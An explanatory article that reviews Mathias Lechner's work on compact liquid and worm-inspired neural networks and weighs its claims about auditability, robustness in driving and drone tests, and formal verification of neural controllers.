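# Mathias Lechner on compact, interpretable neural networks as a route to trustworthy AI

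## Lechner's position and the networks behind it

Mathias Lechner is a computer scientist who designs small neural networks for controlling machines and studies how to prove that a neural network behaves safely. He earned his bachelor's and master's degrees at the Vienna University of Technology (TU Wien) in 2016 and 2017, and a doctorate under Thomas Henzinger at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA) in 2022. According to his Liquid AI staff profile, *Mathias Lechner*, he is now a research affiliate at MIT, where he works with the roboticist Daniela Rus, and co-founder and chief technology officer of Liquid AI. The company's newest models combine gated convolutions with attention, according to its *Introducing LFM3* (2026).

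A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training tunes until the outputs fit a set of examples. Large networks are called black boxes because they have so many parameters that people usually cannot trace a decision to causes they understand. Since 2018, Lechner and his co-authors have instead built controllers from a dozen or two artificial neurons, modelling both the neurons' behaviour and their wiring on the nervous system of a worm.

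Their case for doing so rests on three claims that need different evidence. The first is that people can audit a small network by inspecting it after training to find out what its parts do and what its decisions are based on. The second is that small brain-inspired networks are more robust, meaning they keep behaving correctly when inputs are noisy, deliberately altered or unlike the training data. The third is that safety-critical use calls for formal verification, a mathematical proof that the system meets a stated specification for every input or state covered, because a good score on test data is not enough.

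### Who has said what

The auditing claim is the oldest. Lechner, Hasani and Grosu (2018), in *Neuronal Circuit Policies*, reported small controllers that performed as well as deep networks and had "interpretable dynamics at the cell level". Lechner and Ramin Hasani were then in Radu Grosu's group at TU Wien, and Hasani has been Lechner's closest collaborator since. Lechner, Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2020) put auditability in the title of *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*. They described a car-steering network with 19 control neurons and rated it above far larger black-box systems on interpretability, robustness and generalization. Lechner and Hasani designed and carried out that research together, and the paper draws on Hasani's dissertation.

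In the press, Lechner and Hasani address different parts of the subject. IST Austria's *New Deep Learning Models* (2020), the release that accompanied the steering paper, quotes Lechner on size and noise. He puts the whole system at 75,000 trainable parameters, two orders of magnitude below the usual, and calls its resistance to disturbed images "a direct consequence of the novel neural model and the architecture". Hasani says that anyone can identify the role of every cell in a driving decision, and that this degree of interpretability is "impossible for larger deep learning models". Rus has also connected size with understanding, for instance in comments to VentureBeat.

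Lechner has given few interviews. In the fullest, for Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover a More Flexible Approach to Machine Learning* (2023), he talks about the worm, continuous time and how slow the early networks were, but not about auditing. SiliconANGLE (2025) quoted him as a company officer on the performance and running cost of small models. His doctoral thesis, which he wrote alone, is a better source for his own views on trust.

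Lechner's *Learning Verifiable Representations* (2022) gives three reasons why ordinary deep networks are a problem in safety-critical work. First, millions of parameters determine what a network does, so it is hard to tell why it makes a particular decision, and code audits, a standard way of checking software, no longer apply. Second, small changes to an input can fool the network. In Lechner's example, a mobile robot's network for reading hand gestures classifies a photograph as "stop" with 98.7% confidence, but after a change too slight for a person to see, it classifies the photograph as "speed up" with 99.9% confidence. Third, networks inherit flaws in their training data. If most pictures of cows have grass in the background and most pictures of camels have sand, a network can learn to rely on the background and then misclassify a cow on a beach.

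Only the argument about code audit depends on the network's size. A network of 19 neurons can learn to recognize the grass instead of the cow, just as a large one can, and an attacker can search for harmful changes to its input in the same way. Its small size might help an auditor notice the mistake but does not by itself prevent it.

Lechner then explains the limits of testing. Developers hold back part of their data and measure the network's error on it, which estimates how the network will do on more data from the same source. The estimate does not apply when conditions differ from those under which they collected the data, and it does not measure safety or fairness. He wants guarantees that go "beyond simply evaluating them on a test dataset". He therefore defines robustness strictly, calling a network robust around given samples if no alteration up to a chosen size changes its classification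 of them. In the 2020 release, robustness meant that the car coped with noise added to its camera images. A network can cope with such noise and still fail when an attacker searches for an alteration that defeats it, so passing the noise test is not evidence of robustness as the thesis defines it.

A second gap between the two bodies of work is that the thesis lists the papers on worm-inspired networks among "loosely connected works" that are not part of it. Its proofs concern other kinds of network, so they do not verify the steering controller.

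### The liquid time-constant neuron

A conventional recurrent network carries an internal state forward from moment to moment and updates it in fixed steps. Lechner told Quanta Magazine that such networks "can only tell you what's happening at one, two or three seconds", while a continuous-time network can produce an output for 0.53 seconds or any other time, because each of its neurons follows a differential equation, a rule for how fast the neuron's state is changing at every instant.

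The older form of that rule is dx/dt = −x/τ + f. Here x is the neuron's state, f is the push from its inputs, and τ is the time constant, which sets how quickly the neuron forgets. Left alone, x decays towards zero and loses about 63% of its value in every span of length τ. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, changed the second term. They multiplied f by (A − x), the distance between the state and a fixed value A, and after collecting terms obtained the equation of the LTC (liquid time-constant) network:

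dx/dt = −[1/τ + f(x, I)] x + f(x, I) A

The letter I stands for the input, such as a sensor reading. The function f measures how strongly the input and the other neurons are currently acting on this neuron, and A is the value towards which they pull it. Both f and A are learned in training. In the biology behind the model, x corresponds to the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane, 1/τ to the leak of charge through the membrane, and A to the "reversal potential" of a synapse, which determines whether the synapse excites or inhibits the next cell.

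The equation is new in that f appears twice. In one place f pulls the state towards A, and in the other it adds to the rate of decay, so a strong input makes the neuron respond faster. The effective time constant is τ/(1 + τf). If f stays constant, the state settles at τfA/(1 + τf). With τ = 1 second and A = 1, these formulas give the following values.

| Input strength f (per second) | Effective time constant | Value at which the state settles | State 0.5 s after starting from 0 |
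|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 s | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 s | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.2 s | 0.8 | 0.73 |

Under the older equation, the same inputs would settle the state at 0, 1 and 4, always with a time constant of one second. In the liquid version, quadrupling the input moves the resting point only from 0.5 to 0.8, but the neuron settles two and a half times as fast. The word "liquid" refers to this changing speed. In a working network, f depends on x and on the other neurons, so each neuron's resting point and speed keep changing.

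A value such as f = 4 is possible, even though neural networks often squash signals into the range from 0 to 1. In the first paper on the design, *Liquid Time-constant Recurrent Neural Networks as Universal Approximators*, Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2018) multiplied a squashing function of that kind by a weight for each synapse, and the weight can be larger than 1.

LTC networks did well on ordinary prediction tasks but were not always the best. In the 2020 paper, Hasani and colleagues compared them with four other recurrent designs on seven datasets and reported gains of 5% to 70% on four of them. On road traffic, the LTC network's squared error was 0.099, against 0.169 for an LSTM, the standard recurrent network of the time. The LSTM was more accurate on handwritten digits fed in as a sequence, at 98.4% against 97.6%. Hasani and colleagues also wrote that LTC networks would not be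 the obvious choice for learning long-term dependencies, and that their added expressive power required more time and memory.

### Replacing the solver with a formula

The equation makes the network slow to compute. When f is constant, the solution is a formula that gives the state at any time. For f = 4 and a start at zero, it is x(t) = 0.8(1 − e^(−5t)). When f keeps changing, there is no such ready formula, and a program called a solver has to work forward in many small steps. Lechner told Quanta Magazine that the 2020 network steered the car but "was really slow".

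CfC (closed-form continuous-time) networks, which Hasani, Lechner and others published in 2022, do not need the solver. Hasani had found an approximate formula for the solution, which the network evaluates once for any given time. According to the MIT EECS release *Solving brain dynamics gives rise to flexible machine-learning models*, CfC networks were 220 times faster on a medical prediction task with 8,000 patients. In the release, Rus says that CfC networks "open the way to trustworthy machine learning". The release names Lechner as an author but does not quote him.

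Speed makes larger liquid networks practical, which is useful but complicates Lechner's case, because that case rests on the networks being small. He seemed to want smaller networks instead, and said in the Quanta interview that the next step was to find out "how many, or how few, neurons we actually need" for a task.

### Wiring taken from a worm

The worm is *Caenorhabditis elegans*, about a millimetre long, with 302 neurons and roughly 8,000 connections, which biologists have mapped in full. In their first paper, Lechner and colleagues borrowed the circuit that makes the worm move when someone taps its dish. Four kinds of sensory neuron register the touch and pass the signal through interneurons to two competing command neurons, AVA and AVB. The motor neurons drive the worm forwards when AVB prevails and backwards when AVA does.

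The researchers kept this wiring and trained only the strengths and speeds. To balance a pole on a cart, they fed the pole's angle and the cart's position to the sensory neurons and read the forward and backward motor neurons as "push right" and "push left". They trained the circuit by random search, changing the parameters at random, running the task several times, and keeping the change if the result improved. In one variant, they scored each controller only on its worst runs, so that a lucky run would not inflate its score. The circuit handled five such tasks, including parking a small real rover after training in simulation. However, its four sensory neurons could take in only two measured quantities.

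To get past that limit, the group began designing circuits in the style of the worm's instead of copying one directly. In *Designing Worm-inspired Neural Networks for Interpretable Robotic Control*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2019) used recurring patterns of connection between pairs of neurons as building blocks. The neural circuit policy (NCP) of 2020 generalizes the layout. It arranges LTC neurons in the worm's order of sensory, inter-, command and motor neurons, and omits most of the possible connections. In the steering network, 32 features of the camera image feed 19 neurons through 253 synapses. There would be 969 synapses if every neuron took a signal from every feature and every neuron, including itself.

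The auditing claim seems plausible because signals run mainly in one direction, through few links, to a single steering command, and a person can plot the activity of all 19 neurons along a stretch of road and look for what each one tracks. But a convolutional head, an image-processing network, first turns the camera's pixels into the 32 features, so an auditor who understands all 19 neurons still has to find out what those features mean. If each synapse has four adjustable parameters, as in the 2018 model, the 253 synapses account for about a thousand of the 75,000 parameters in the whole system. Nearly all the others must belong to the head, which is a small but conventional deep network.

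A network of liquid neurons does not automatically have sparse wiring. In the CfC work that Quanta Magazine described in 2023, every neuron connected to every other, and the group still hoped to learn from the worm which connections to keep.

### A bounded state and a safe decision

LTC networks do have a proven guarantee that each neuron's state stays within fixed limits, however large the input. For the neuron in the table, A = 1. When its state x reaches 1, the pull towards A is zero because the distance A − x is zero, and the leak pulls the state down, so the state cannot rise further. When x reaches 0, the leak vanishes and the pull towards A is upwards or zero, so the state cannot fall further. The input enters the equation only through f, so a huge input can move the neuron towards 1 faster but never past it. For a neuron with many connections, Hasani and colleagues prove that the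 state stays between the lowest and highest of its A values, counting zero among them, and that the effective time constant also stays within fixed limits.

This limit is useful in a robot because a broken sensor that suddenly reports an enormous number will not send the controller's internal values off to infinity, as it could in a continuous-time network without such a limit. Sriram Sankaranarayanan, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado who commented for Quanta Magazine, considered the main contribution to be that stability is "baked into these systems by their sheer structure". But many conventional networks also keep their neurons within a fixed range by passing every signal through a squashing function.

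The guarantee also requires f to be zero or positive, and the proof assumes a squashing function with that property. The 2020 paper mentions tanh as another option, but tanh can go negative. With f = −2 in the example, the equation becomes dx/dt = x − 2, and a state that starts at zero decreases without limit. The bound also depends on the solver. With f = 4 and a step of half a second, explicit Euler, the simplest textbook method, moves the state from 0 to 2 in one step, twice the supposed maximum. The solver that Hasani and colleagues designed gives 0.57, and it stays within the bound at any step size because each step amounts to a weighted average of the old state, A and zero. For CfC networks the bound would need a separate argument, since their formula only approximates the solution of the equation.

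Even where every condition holds, the bound only keeps the network's state within a fixed range and doesn't ensure correct steering. If 0 means full left and 1 means full right, a controller that outputs 0.8 when the correct value is 0.2 will steer off the road with its state still within bounds. Hasani and colleagues also prove that LTC networks, given enough neurons, can approximate the path of any smooth dynamical system over a finite time. This is a strength, as they say, but it also means that the equation rules out very little. Whether a car follows the lane or leaves the road depends on the parameters set in training.

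The bound doesn't guarantee robustness in the thesis's sense either. In the table, moving f from 1 to 4 shifts the resting state from 0.5 to 0.8, and a very small change in the input can cause that shift if training has produced a large weight and a steep squashing function. To prove a steering network safe, someone would first have to define safe, for example by requiring that altering any of a given set of road images by less than a certain amount never changes the steering angle by more than a degree. The proof would then have to cover the convolutional head and the 19 neurons together.

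## What the driving and drone tests showed

### Reading single neurons

Lechner's group first tried auditing on circuits small enough to describe neuron by neuron. They plotted each neuron's activity while their worm circuit balanced a pole, and found that training had produced two competing halves. One half ran through the command neuron AVA and kept the pole from falling to the left, while the other ran through AVB and kept it from falling to the right. When the circuit parked a rover, one sensory neuron received the start signal, AVB controlled the left turn and AVA controlled the right turn. In a task where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, AVA and AVB did not work strictly against each other, but the more active one still determined which way the car pushed.

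Descriptions like these depend on who is looking at the plots. Later that year, in *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed*, Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2018) proposed a measure to supplement them. They compared each neuron's activity with that of a motor neuron and took the slopes between successive points. A neuron counts as a positive contributor if the slopes are mostly upward, as a negative one if they are mostly downward, and otherwise as one that switches roles during the task. For the motor neuron that turns the rover right, AVA was classed as positive and AVB as switching.

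The published rule cannot produce that last result. It calls a neuron positive if its upward slopes number more than half its downward ones, and negative if its downward slopes number more than half its upward ones. A neuron with 60 upward and 40 downward slopes is both, and every active neuron gets at least one label, so the researchers presumably used a different cut-off from the one they published. Even a corrected measure would only describe which neurons are active together. AVA is active during right turns, but it could be causing the turns or responding to them. Silencing AVA and checking whether the rover can still turn right would be a more direct test.

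### Nineteen neurons and the network in front of them

The 2020 lane-keeping study applied the same kind of inspection to a real car. In the car's network, a convolutional head passes 32 features to the 19 control neurons. The researchers trained both parts together on recordings of human driving.

To inspect the controller, Lechner and his colleagues replayed a drive, recomputed each neuron's activity, and coloured the car's route to show it. A neuron that is active only in left-hand bends is easy to spot on such a map. They also used principal component analysis, which looks for the few combinations of neurons that account for most of the variation in a network's activity. If one or two combinations are enough, a person can follow those instead of every neuron. *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* compares 13 cells of the NCP with the 64 cells of an LSTM in this way.

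For the convolutional head, the researchers used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that the network responds to most. They made the maps with VisualBackProp, which averages the responses in each layer of the head and multiplies the averages together from the deepest layer back to the image. Hasani told IST Austria that the networks concentrated on the kerb and the horizon, which he called "unique among artificial intelligence systems".

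The maps of neural activity describe the controller and the saliency maps describe the head, but explaining a decision requires connecting the two. Even if an auditor finds that one of the 19 neurons is active in every left-hand bend, they still don't know whether the head detected the bend from the edge of the road or from a row of trees that happened to line the left-hand bends in the training data. A saliency map might show that the trees mattered, but not how they changed the steering.

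The count of 19 neurons and the most impressive size comparisons both leave out the head, which has most of the parameters. According to Synced's *MIT, TU Wien & IST Austria Brain-Based AI Self-Drives* (2020), the control network was 970 times sparser than the LSTM, but the full system was only 63 times smaller than the convolutional network in the same comparison.

Zachary Lipton's essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), which the steering paper cites, explains why a small count is not enough. Lipton rejects the idea that some kinds of model are interpretable by definition. A linear model with thousands of inputs can be harder to follow than a compact neural network, which favours Lechner's emphasis on size. But one form of transparency he describes also requires each input to mean something to a person. Training produced the 32 features without labels, so they do not meet that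 condition unless someone finds out what they stand for.

The steering paper also cites Cynthia Rudin, who made the best-known case for interpretable models in 2019. She argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should use models people can understand directly, instead of explaining a black box afterwards. In her view, an explanation that sometimes disagrees with the black box can mislead, and one that always agreed would make the black box unnecessary. She adds that saliency maps show where a network is looking but not what it does with the information. The 19-neuron controller partly meets her standard, but the convolutional head is the kind of network she warns about, and saliency maps are the kind of explanation she objects to.

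### Measuring whether a neuron is readable

Hasani and Rus, without Lechner, later helped develop a more systematic test. In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) started from quantities that people understand, such as a car's distance from the centre of the lane and its angle to the road. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict the neuron's activity from those quantities. Each route through the tree is a rule, such as "right of centre and pointing further right".

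Their most useful score, the mutual information gap, measures how much more information the best-matching neuron gives about a rule than the next-best neuron. When the score is high, an auditor can check whether a rule is in force by looking at one neuron instead of many. In simulated driving from camera images, the NCP scored 0.39, the LSTM 0.20 and the CfC network 0.14. The CfC network also needed 5.5 rules per neuron, the most of the six designs, against 4.1 for the NCP. The NCP also had the highest gap in a simulated running task, where the CfC network was second from last.

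This is good evidence that NCPs are easier to read than other small controllers, but it does not extend to liquid networks in general. The comparison may also be biased, because Wang and colleagues scored only the command neurons of the NCP but the whole recurrent state of the LSTM and the CfC network. They relied on earlier research linking shorter rules to faster human responses and did not ask people to use the explanations. They acknowledge that each rule describes a single moment and that someone has to choose the physical quantities in advance.

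Farsang, Lechner and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses Does it Make a Difference?*, tested whether the liquid neurons or the sparse wiring made the cells readable. They compared liquid neurons with neurons from the older continuous-time network (CT-RNN), in both sparse and fully connected circuits, and measured how closely each neuron's activity followed the curve of the road. In summer driving, the average correlation was 0.66 for liquid neurons with either kind of wiring, 0.65 for 19 older neurons with sparse wiring, and 0.40 for 64 older neurons with full wiring. Either liquid neurons or sparse wiring was therefore enough to raise the score. But these networks were trained to output the curvature of the road, so a neuron that follows the curve may simply resemble the output. An auditor can use its activity to determine when the car is turning, which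 is already visible, but not why it is turning.

### Noise in the camera image

The 2020 study tested robustness on a private track with narrow roads and no lane markings. The researchers found that no network trained on public roads coped well there, so they trained separate ones, including the NCP, on recordings of a person driving the track. They then tested the NCP, a convolutional network, an LSTM and a CT-RNN in the car, adding random noise to the camera images at three increasing levels.

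The LSTM predicted steering best on recorded data but drove badly once the researchers added noise to its images. That result supports the NCP and Lechner's warning about relying on test data. It is weaker evidence for comparing the designs, because the researchers chose the training settings by trial and, to save computing time, did not search them exhaustively. They wrote that a systematic search could presumably improve performance, so an LSTM with better settings might have coped with the noise.

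Lechner credited the NCP's resistance to noise to both the neuron model and the architecture. Farsang and colleagues tested the two separately in a driving simulator, running each network 125 times in each season at each noise level. At the lower of two noise levels, only the fully connected CT-RNN crashed. At the higher level, the results were as follows.

| Neurons | Wiring | Parameters | Summer runs with a crash | Winter runs with a crash |
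|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 liquid (LTC) | sparse | 1,833 | 11% | 1% |
| 19 liquid (LTC) | full | 6,365 | 18% | 2% |
| 19 older (CT-RNN) | sparse | 482 | 20% | 8% |
| 64 older (CT-RNN) | sparse | 1,828 | 5% | 3% |
| 64 older (CT-RNN) | full | 8,320 | 68% | 25% |

The sparse wiring clearly helped, especially with the older neurons. In 2018, Hasani and colleagues had also found that the worm's own wiring did better than random circuits of the same size. On pole balancing it scored 866 on average, against 138 for the random circuits, although both sets of results varied widely.

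The case for the liquid neuron is less clear. With 19 sparsely wired neurons each, the liquid network crashed less often than the older one, but it had almost four times as many parameters. When Farsang and colleagues matched the parameter counts by giving the older network 64 neurons, it crashed in about 10 of 250 runs, against about 15 for the liquid network. That difference is too small to show which is better. The evidence supports Lechner's claims about the architecture more than those about the neuron model, though none of these networks was an LSTM.

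### Flying a drone somewhere new

In *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks* (2023), Chahine, Hasani and six co-authors, including Lechner, set a harder test than adding noise to images of the same place. A drone had to find a familiar object in unfamiliar surroundings.

A human pilot flew the drone towards targets in a wood in summer, autumn and winter. The researchers then trained six kinds of network to copy the pilot's commands from the camera images. Two were liquid networks: an NCP and a CfC network with the same sparse wiring. The others were an LSTM, two continuous-time designs called GRU-ODE and ODE-RNN, and a TCN, which applies convolutions over time. All six used the same convolutional head design. The researchers varied the brightness, contrast and colour of the training images, and used an automatic search to choose training settings, which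 the 2020 study had lacked.

In the main test the drone started about 10 metres from a red camping chair. A flight succeeded if the drone came within two metres and kept the chair in the centre of the picture for ten seconds. It failed if the drone lost the chair for good or took more than 30 seconds to reach it. The researchers flew each network 40 times at each of four sites: the training wood, another part of the wood, a lawn on the MIT campus, and a brick patio with other chairs nearby, some of them red. The numbers of successful flights out of 40, converted from percentages, were as follows.

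| Network | Training Woods | Alternative Woods | Urban Lawn | Urban Patio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CfC | 34 | 38 | 36 | 27 |
| NCP | 40 | 38 | 23 | 21 |
| LSTM | 33 | 37 | 25 | 11 |
| ODE-RNN | 25 | 33 | 7 | 10 |
| GRU-ODE | 20 | 7 | 13 | 7 |
| TCN | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the patio, the CfC network succeeded in 67.5% of flights, the NCP in 52.5% and the LSTM in 27.5%. If the flights were independent, the 95% ranges for the underlying success rates are 52–80% for the CfC network, 37–67% for the NCP and 16–43% for the LSTM. The CfC network's range does not overlap with the LSTM's, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between them. The NCP's range does overlap with the LSTM's, but two equally good networks would differ by ten or more successful flights only about one time in 25. The NCP's lead over the LSTM is therefore probably real, though much less certain than the CfC network's.

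On the lawn, the CfC network was again clearly ahead, succeeding in 90% of flights against 62.5% for the LSTM. The NCP succeeded in 57.5%, two flights fewer than the LSTM, which is too small a difference to rank one above the other.

These calculations apply to the particular networks that flew. Chahine and colleagues selected one final trained model of each design, and training the same design again from a different random start can produce a network that flies better or worse. Forty flights with one CfC network are good evidence about that network but much weaker evidence about CfC networks in general. Flights on the same day also share light and wind conditions, so they are not fully independent.

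The range tests used the same wood as training but started the drone further away, with ten flights at each distance. From 20 metres, twice the usual training distance, the CfC network reached the chair nine times, the NCP five times, the ODE-RNN once and the others never. The CfC network's lead over the four non-liquid networks is too large to put down to chance. Its lead over the NCP could be chance, since two equally good networks would differ by that much about one time in seven. From 30 metres, the CfC network succeeded twice, the NCP once and the others never, but these differences are too small to prove much. The published table contains at least one error, since it gives the TCN a 5% success rate from 10 metres, which is impossible in ten flights.

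The CfC network also did better in further tests. It completed 70% of runs past three chairs in a row, with decoys nearby, against 30% for the LSTM. It followed a moving chair through 8.8 checkpoints on average, against 5.8. It had more trouble when the researchers covered half of the chair, and its success rate on the lawn fell to about 60%.

Chahine and colleagues conclude that this level of robustness is "exclusive to liquid networks", in both the LTC and the CfC form. In their table, however, the LSTM did slightly better than the NCP on the lawn, which contradicts the claim for the LTC form. The flights support a narrower conclusion, that one sparse CfC network handled new surroundings better than five other small networks. The researchers did not fly a large model, which they thought would need too much computing power to run on a drone.

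They attribute the advantage to liquid networks capturing cause and effect, and they cite a proof that LTC networks are a type of causal model. The results don't fit that explanation well. The proof applies to the LTC equation, which the NCP uses. The CfC network only approximates that equation's solution, yet it succeeded 36 times on the lawn, compared with 23 for the NCP, so some other difference between the two must matter a great deal.

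The flights also showed that a network can have a good saliency map and still steer badly, so an auditor who looked only at the map could wrongly approve it. In some failed flights, the map showed that the LSTM's convolutional head had picked out the chair, but the drone flew away from it anyway.

The CfC network flew the drone best, but CfC networks were among the hardest to interpret in the tests by Wang and colleagues, which is a further difficulty for anyone who wants one network to be both robust and easy to audit. The drone's CfC network had sparse wiring and might be easier to interpret than theirs, but its success in flight doesn't show that it is.

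### A later test on a small car

Alessio Lomuscio, a professor of AI safety at Imperial College London who was not involved in the drone study, called its results remarkable in MIT's announcement. He said the approach would help make robots more reliable if other experiments confirmed the findings.

Clement, Farsang and colleagues (2025) provide a partial check in *Depth Matters*, though it is not fully independent because they work at TU Wien and include Radu Grosu, who helped supervise the 2020 study. They recorded an experienced driver steering a one-tenth-scale car around five indoor tracks and trained 20 combinations of image network and controller. The LTC and CfC controllers had 19 neurons in the NCP layout, while the LSTM had 64 units. The fourth controller, LRC, is a newer relative of the liquid networks. Four of the five image networks used depth measurements as well as colour.

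On recorded data, the LSTM had the lowest error with four of the five image networks. The researchers then tested whether the most promising combinations could drive the car for five laps without crashing. Four succeeded, two with an LSTM, one with a CfC network and one with an LRC network. Neither of the LTC controllers they tried finished. They did not test the combination closest to the 2020 system, an LTC controller with colour images only, on the car because its error on recorded data was too high for it to qualify.

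That way of choosing may have been unfair to it, since the combination with the lowest error, which used an LSTM, crashed on the track. The CfC network succeeded with the same image network, so on clean images this test gives some support to the view that liquid networks drive better than one would expect from their scores on recorded data.

The result with noise was the opposite of the one in 2020. Clement and colleagues added random noise to the input of the four successful combinations. Only one, an LSTM, kept driving, and it still did so when they doubled and then tripled the noise. The CfC network, the LRC network and the other LSTM all crashed. This is a direct counterexample to the idea that only liquid networks can keep a car on course through heavy noise, but the test does not meet Lomuscio's condition. It also does not prove that LSTMs are more robust. Because one LSTM failed too,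 the way the surviving system combined colour and depth may have mattered more than its controller.

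## What can be formally proved, and for how large a network

A formal proof, unlike a driving or flight test, also covers inputs nobody has tried. In his doctoral research, Lechner studied which networks allow such proofs.

### Turning a network into constraints

A verifier is a program that searches for an input that makes a network break a specification. For example, a toy network with one neuron might compute y = x − max(0, x − 0.5), with the specification that y must not exceed 0.6 for any x from 0 to 1. The max(0, ·) step, called ReLU, is very common in deep networks. The verifier writes the network's arithmetic, the range of x and the opposite of the specification (y > 0.6) as constraints, then uses a solver to check whether any x satisfies all of them.

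The ReLU creates two cases. If x is below 0.5, the ReLU outputs 0 and y equals x, so y is also below 0.5. Otherwise, the ReLU outputs x − 0.5 and y is 0.5. Neither case allows y > 0.6, so the specification holds. If the limit had been 0.4, the solver would have returned a counterexample such as x = 0.45.

Lechner describes two kinds of solver for verification. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) handles linear inequalities over real and whole numbers, and satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) handles richer logical formulas. With either, each ReLU can double the number of cases, so 19 ReLUs give up to 524,288 cases and 300 give up to about 2 × 10^90. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete in the number of ReLUs. A proposed counterexample can be checked quickly, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly.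 No known algorithm is fast in every case, though no one has proved that such an algorithm is impossible.

Faster methods over-approximate. Without working through the cases, they calculate a range that certainly contains every possible output. In the toy network, x lies between 0 and 1 and the ReLU's output between 0 and 0.5, so simple interval arithmetic puts y between −0.5 and 1. That range is correct but too loose to show that y stays below 0.6. The best tools therefore alternate between the two approaches, computing a range, splitting the problem where the range is too loose, and computing again. Splitting at x = 0.5 fixes whether the ReLU is active in each half, so the network is a straight line in each and easy to check.

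The computation needed for a proof therefore depends heavily on how many ReLUs the ranges leave unsettled, as well as on the total number of ReLUs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a tool called Relusplitter that rewrites a network to compute the same function with more unsettled ReLUs, which makes the same property harder to prove.

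### Compression can undo a proof

Before installing a network in a phone or a car, companies often quantize it, which means storing its numbers and doing its arithmetic as low-precision integers, typically with 8 bits. According to rough figures in Lechner's thesis, multiplying two 8-bit integers takes a twentieth of the energy of multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers.

With Mirco Giacobbe and Henzinger, Lechner showed that a proof for the original network does not carry over to the quantized one. A network can lose robustness when bits are removed and regain it when more are removed. As an invented example, suppose that under the most harmful permitted change to an image, the right class scores the sum of two weights of 0.3 each, and the wrong class scores 0.58. Rounding has the following effect.

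| Binary digits after the point | Right class | Wrong class | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rounding | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.58 | right |
| 3 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 | 0.625 | wrong |
| 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 | right |

The researchers found the same thing in a classifier of handwritten digits with 890 neurons. They compared the original network with 7-bit and 8-bit versions, and all eight possible combinations of robust and vulnerable across the three networks occurred among the test images. They also needed more bits for acceptable robustness than the accuracy scores suggested. In a separate test on synthetic data, they looked for the largest difference in predicted maths grades between two students who differed only in gender, and the gap widened as they removed bits.

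Their method is slow because it reproduces the integer arithmetic exactly. Individual checks on the digit classifier took up to 16 hours, with a median of 3 hours 41 minutes. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, then found three ways to shorten the formula. They calculated a range for each neuron and deleted the parts of the formula that the ranges already settled. They gave each variable only as many bits as its range required. They also kept only one multiplication when the same input was multiplied by the same weight more than once. Together these changes made verification up to 1,000 times faster than with simple encodings.

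The same paper proves that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes every problem in NP and probably some harder ones, though nobody has proved that any of them are harder. Lechner explains the result by saying that quantization allows hard problems, as well as networks, to be described more compactly.

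This result needs care when applied to ordinary 8-bit networks, because simple robustness questions about them stay in NP, like those about ReLU networks. When the number of bits is fixed, a counterexample is a list of 8-bit values that can be checked by running the network once. The harder result must depend on how the problem is written down, for instance on giving the number of bits as a variable, so that a few digits can specify an enormous word length. It also allows specifications that refer to individual bits, and Henzinger and his co-authors called for research on other kinds. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) studies one of these, a restricted logic of bit operations whose satisfiability problem is only NP-complete.

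Solvers are fast on ReLU networks because these consist of linear pieces. Rounding breaks each piece into tiny steps. Having fewer neurons therefore makes verification easier, but storing the network's numbers with fewer bits can make a proof harder to find and can remove the robustness that one hoped to prove.

The 2026 competition included three traffic-sign classifiers that stored most of their weights in one bit each. No tool proved robustness in any of the 45 test cases, mainly because the networks were not robust. The winning tool found counterexamples in 36 of the cases.

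### Certifying a controller that never stops

Each command a robot's network gives changes what the robot senses next, so proving that the network classifies an image correctly is not enough. In *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues wanted to prove that a controller and the system it controls would stay safe together indefinitely.

Their controllers were Bayesian neural networks, which draw each weight from a probability distribution instead of giving it a fixed value. This lets the networks express uncertainty. The distributions are usually bell curves, which never quite reach zero, so an extremely unlikely draw could produce almost any command. The network is therefore unsafe by a strict definition.

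Rejecting extreme weights can keep a system within safe limits, as an example with one weight shows. Suppose a car's distance x from the centre of its lane becomes (1.2 − w)x at each step, where the controller draws the weight w from a bell curve with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.1. About three draws in 100,000 fall below 0.2, and the car then moves away from the centre. If the controller accepts only draws between 0.4 and 0.8, two standard deviations either side of the mean, the distance always shrinks, so a car that starts within one metre of the centre stays within one metre. This two-metre band is a positive invariant, a set of states that the system cannot leave once it is inside.

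For realistic systems, the band is not obvious, so the method searches for one:

1. Choose an interval of permitted values for each weight.
2. Train a second network, with fixed weights, to classify states as inside or outside a proposed safe region.
3. Ask a MILP solver for a counterexample. This can be a starting state outside the region, an unsafe state inside it, or a step that leaves it for some permitted choice of weights.
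4. If the solver finds one, add it to the training data, retrain the second network and search again.
5. If there is none, the region is a certificate, and the controller must from then on reject any weights outside the intervals.

The proof is by induction. The system starts in the region, no step takes it out, and nothing in the region is unsafe. Earlier methods for Bayesian networks relied on sampling, so they gave only statistical guarantees over a limited time. If the search finds no certificate, the controller may still be safe.

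The controllers were tiny, with at most 16 hidden neurons. Lechner and colleagues certified one for collision avoidance in 154 seconds, with its weights restricted to within two standard deviations of their means. This worked only with bootstrapped data, meaning examples generated before the search began. The restriction also changes the controller considerably. If a network has 50 independent weights, all of them fall within that range in only about one draw in ten, so the certificate covers a small part of the original distribution.

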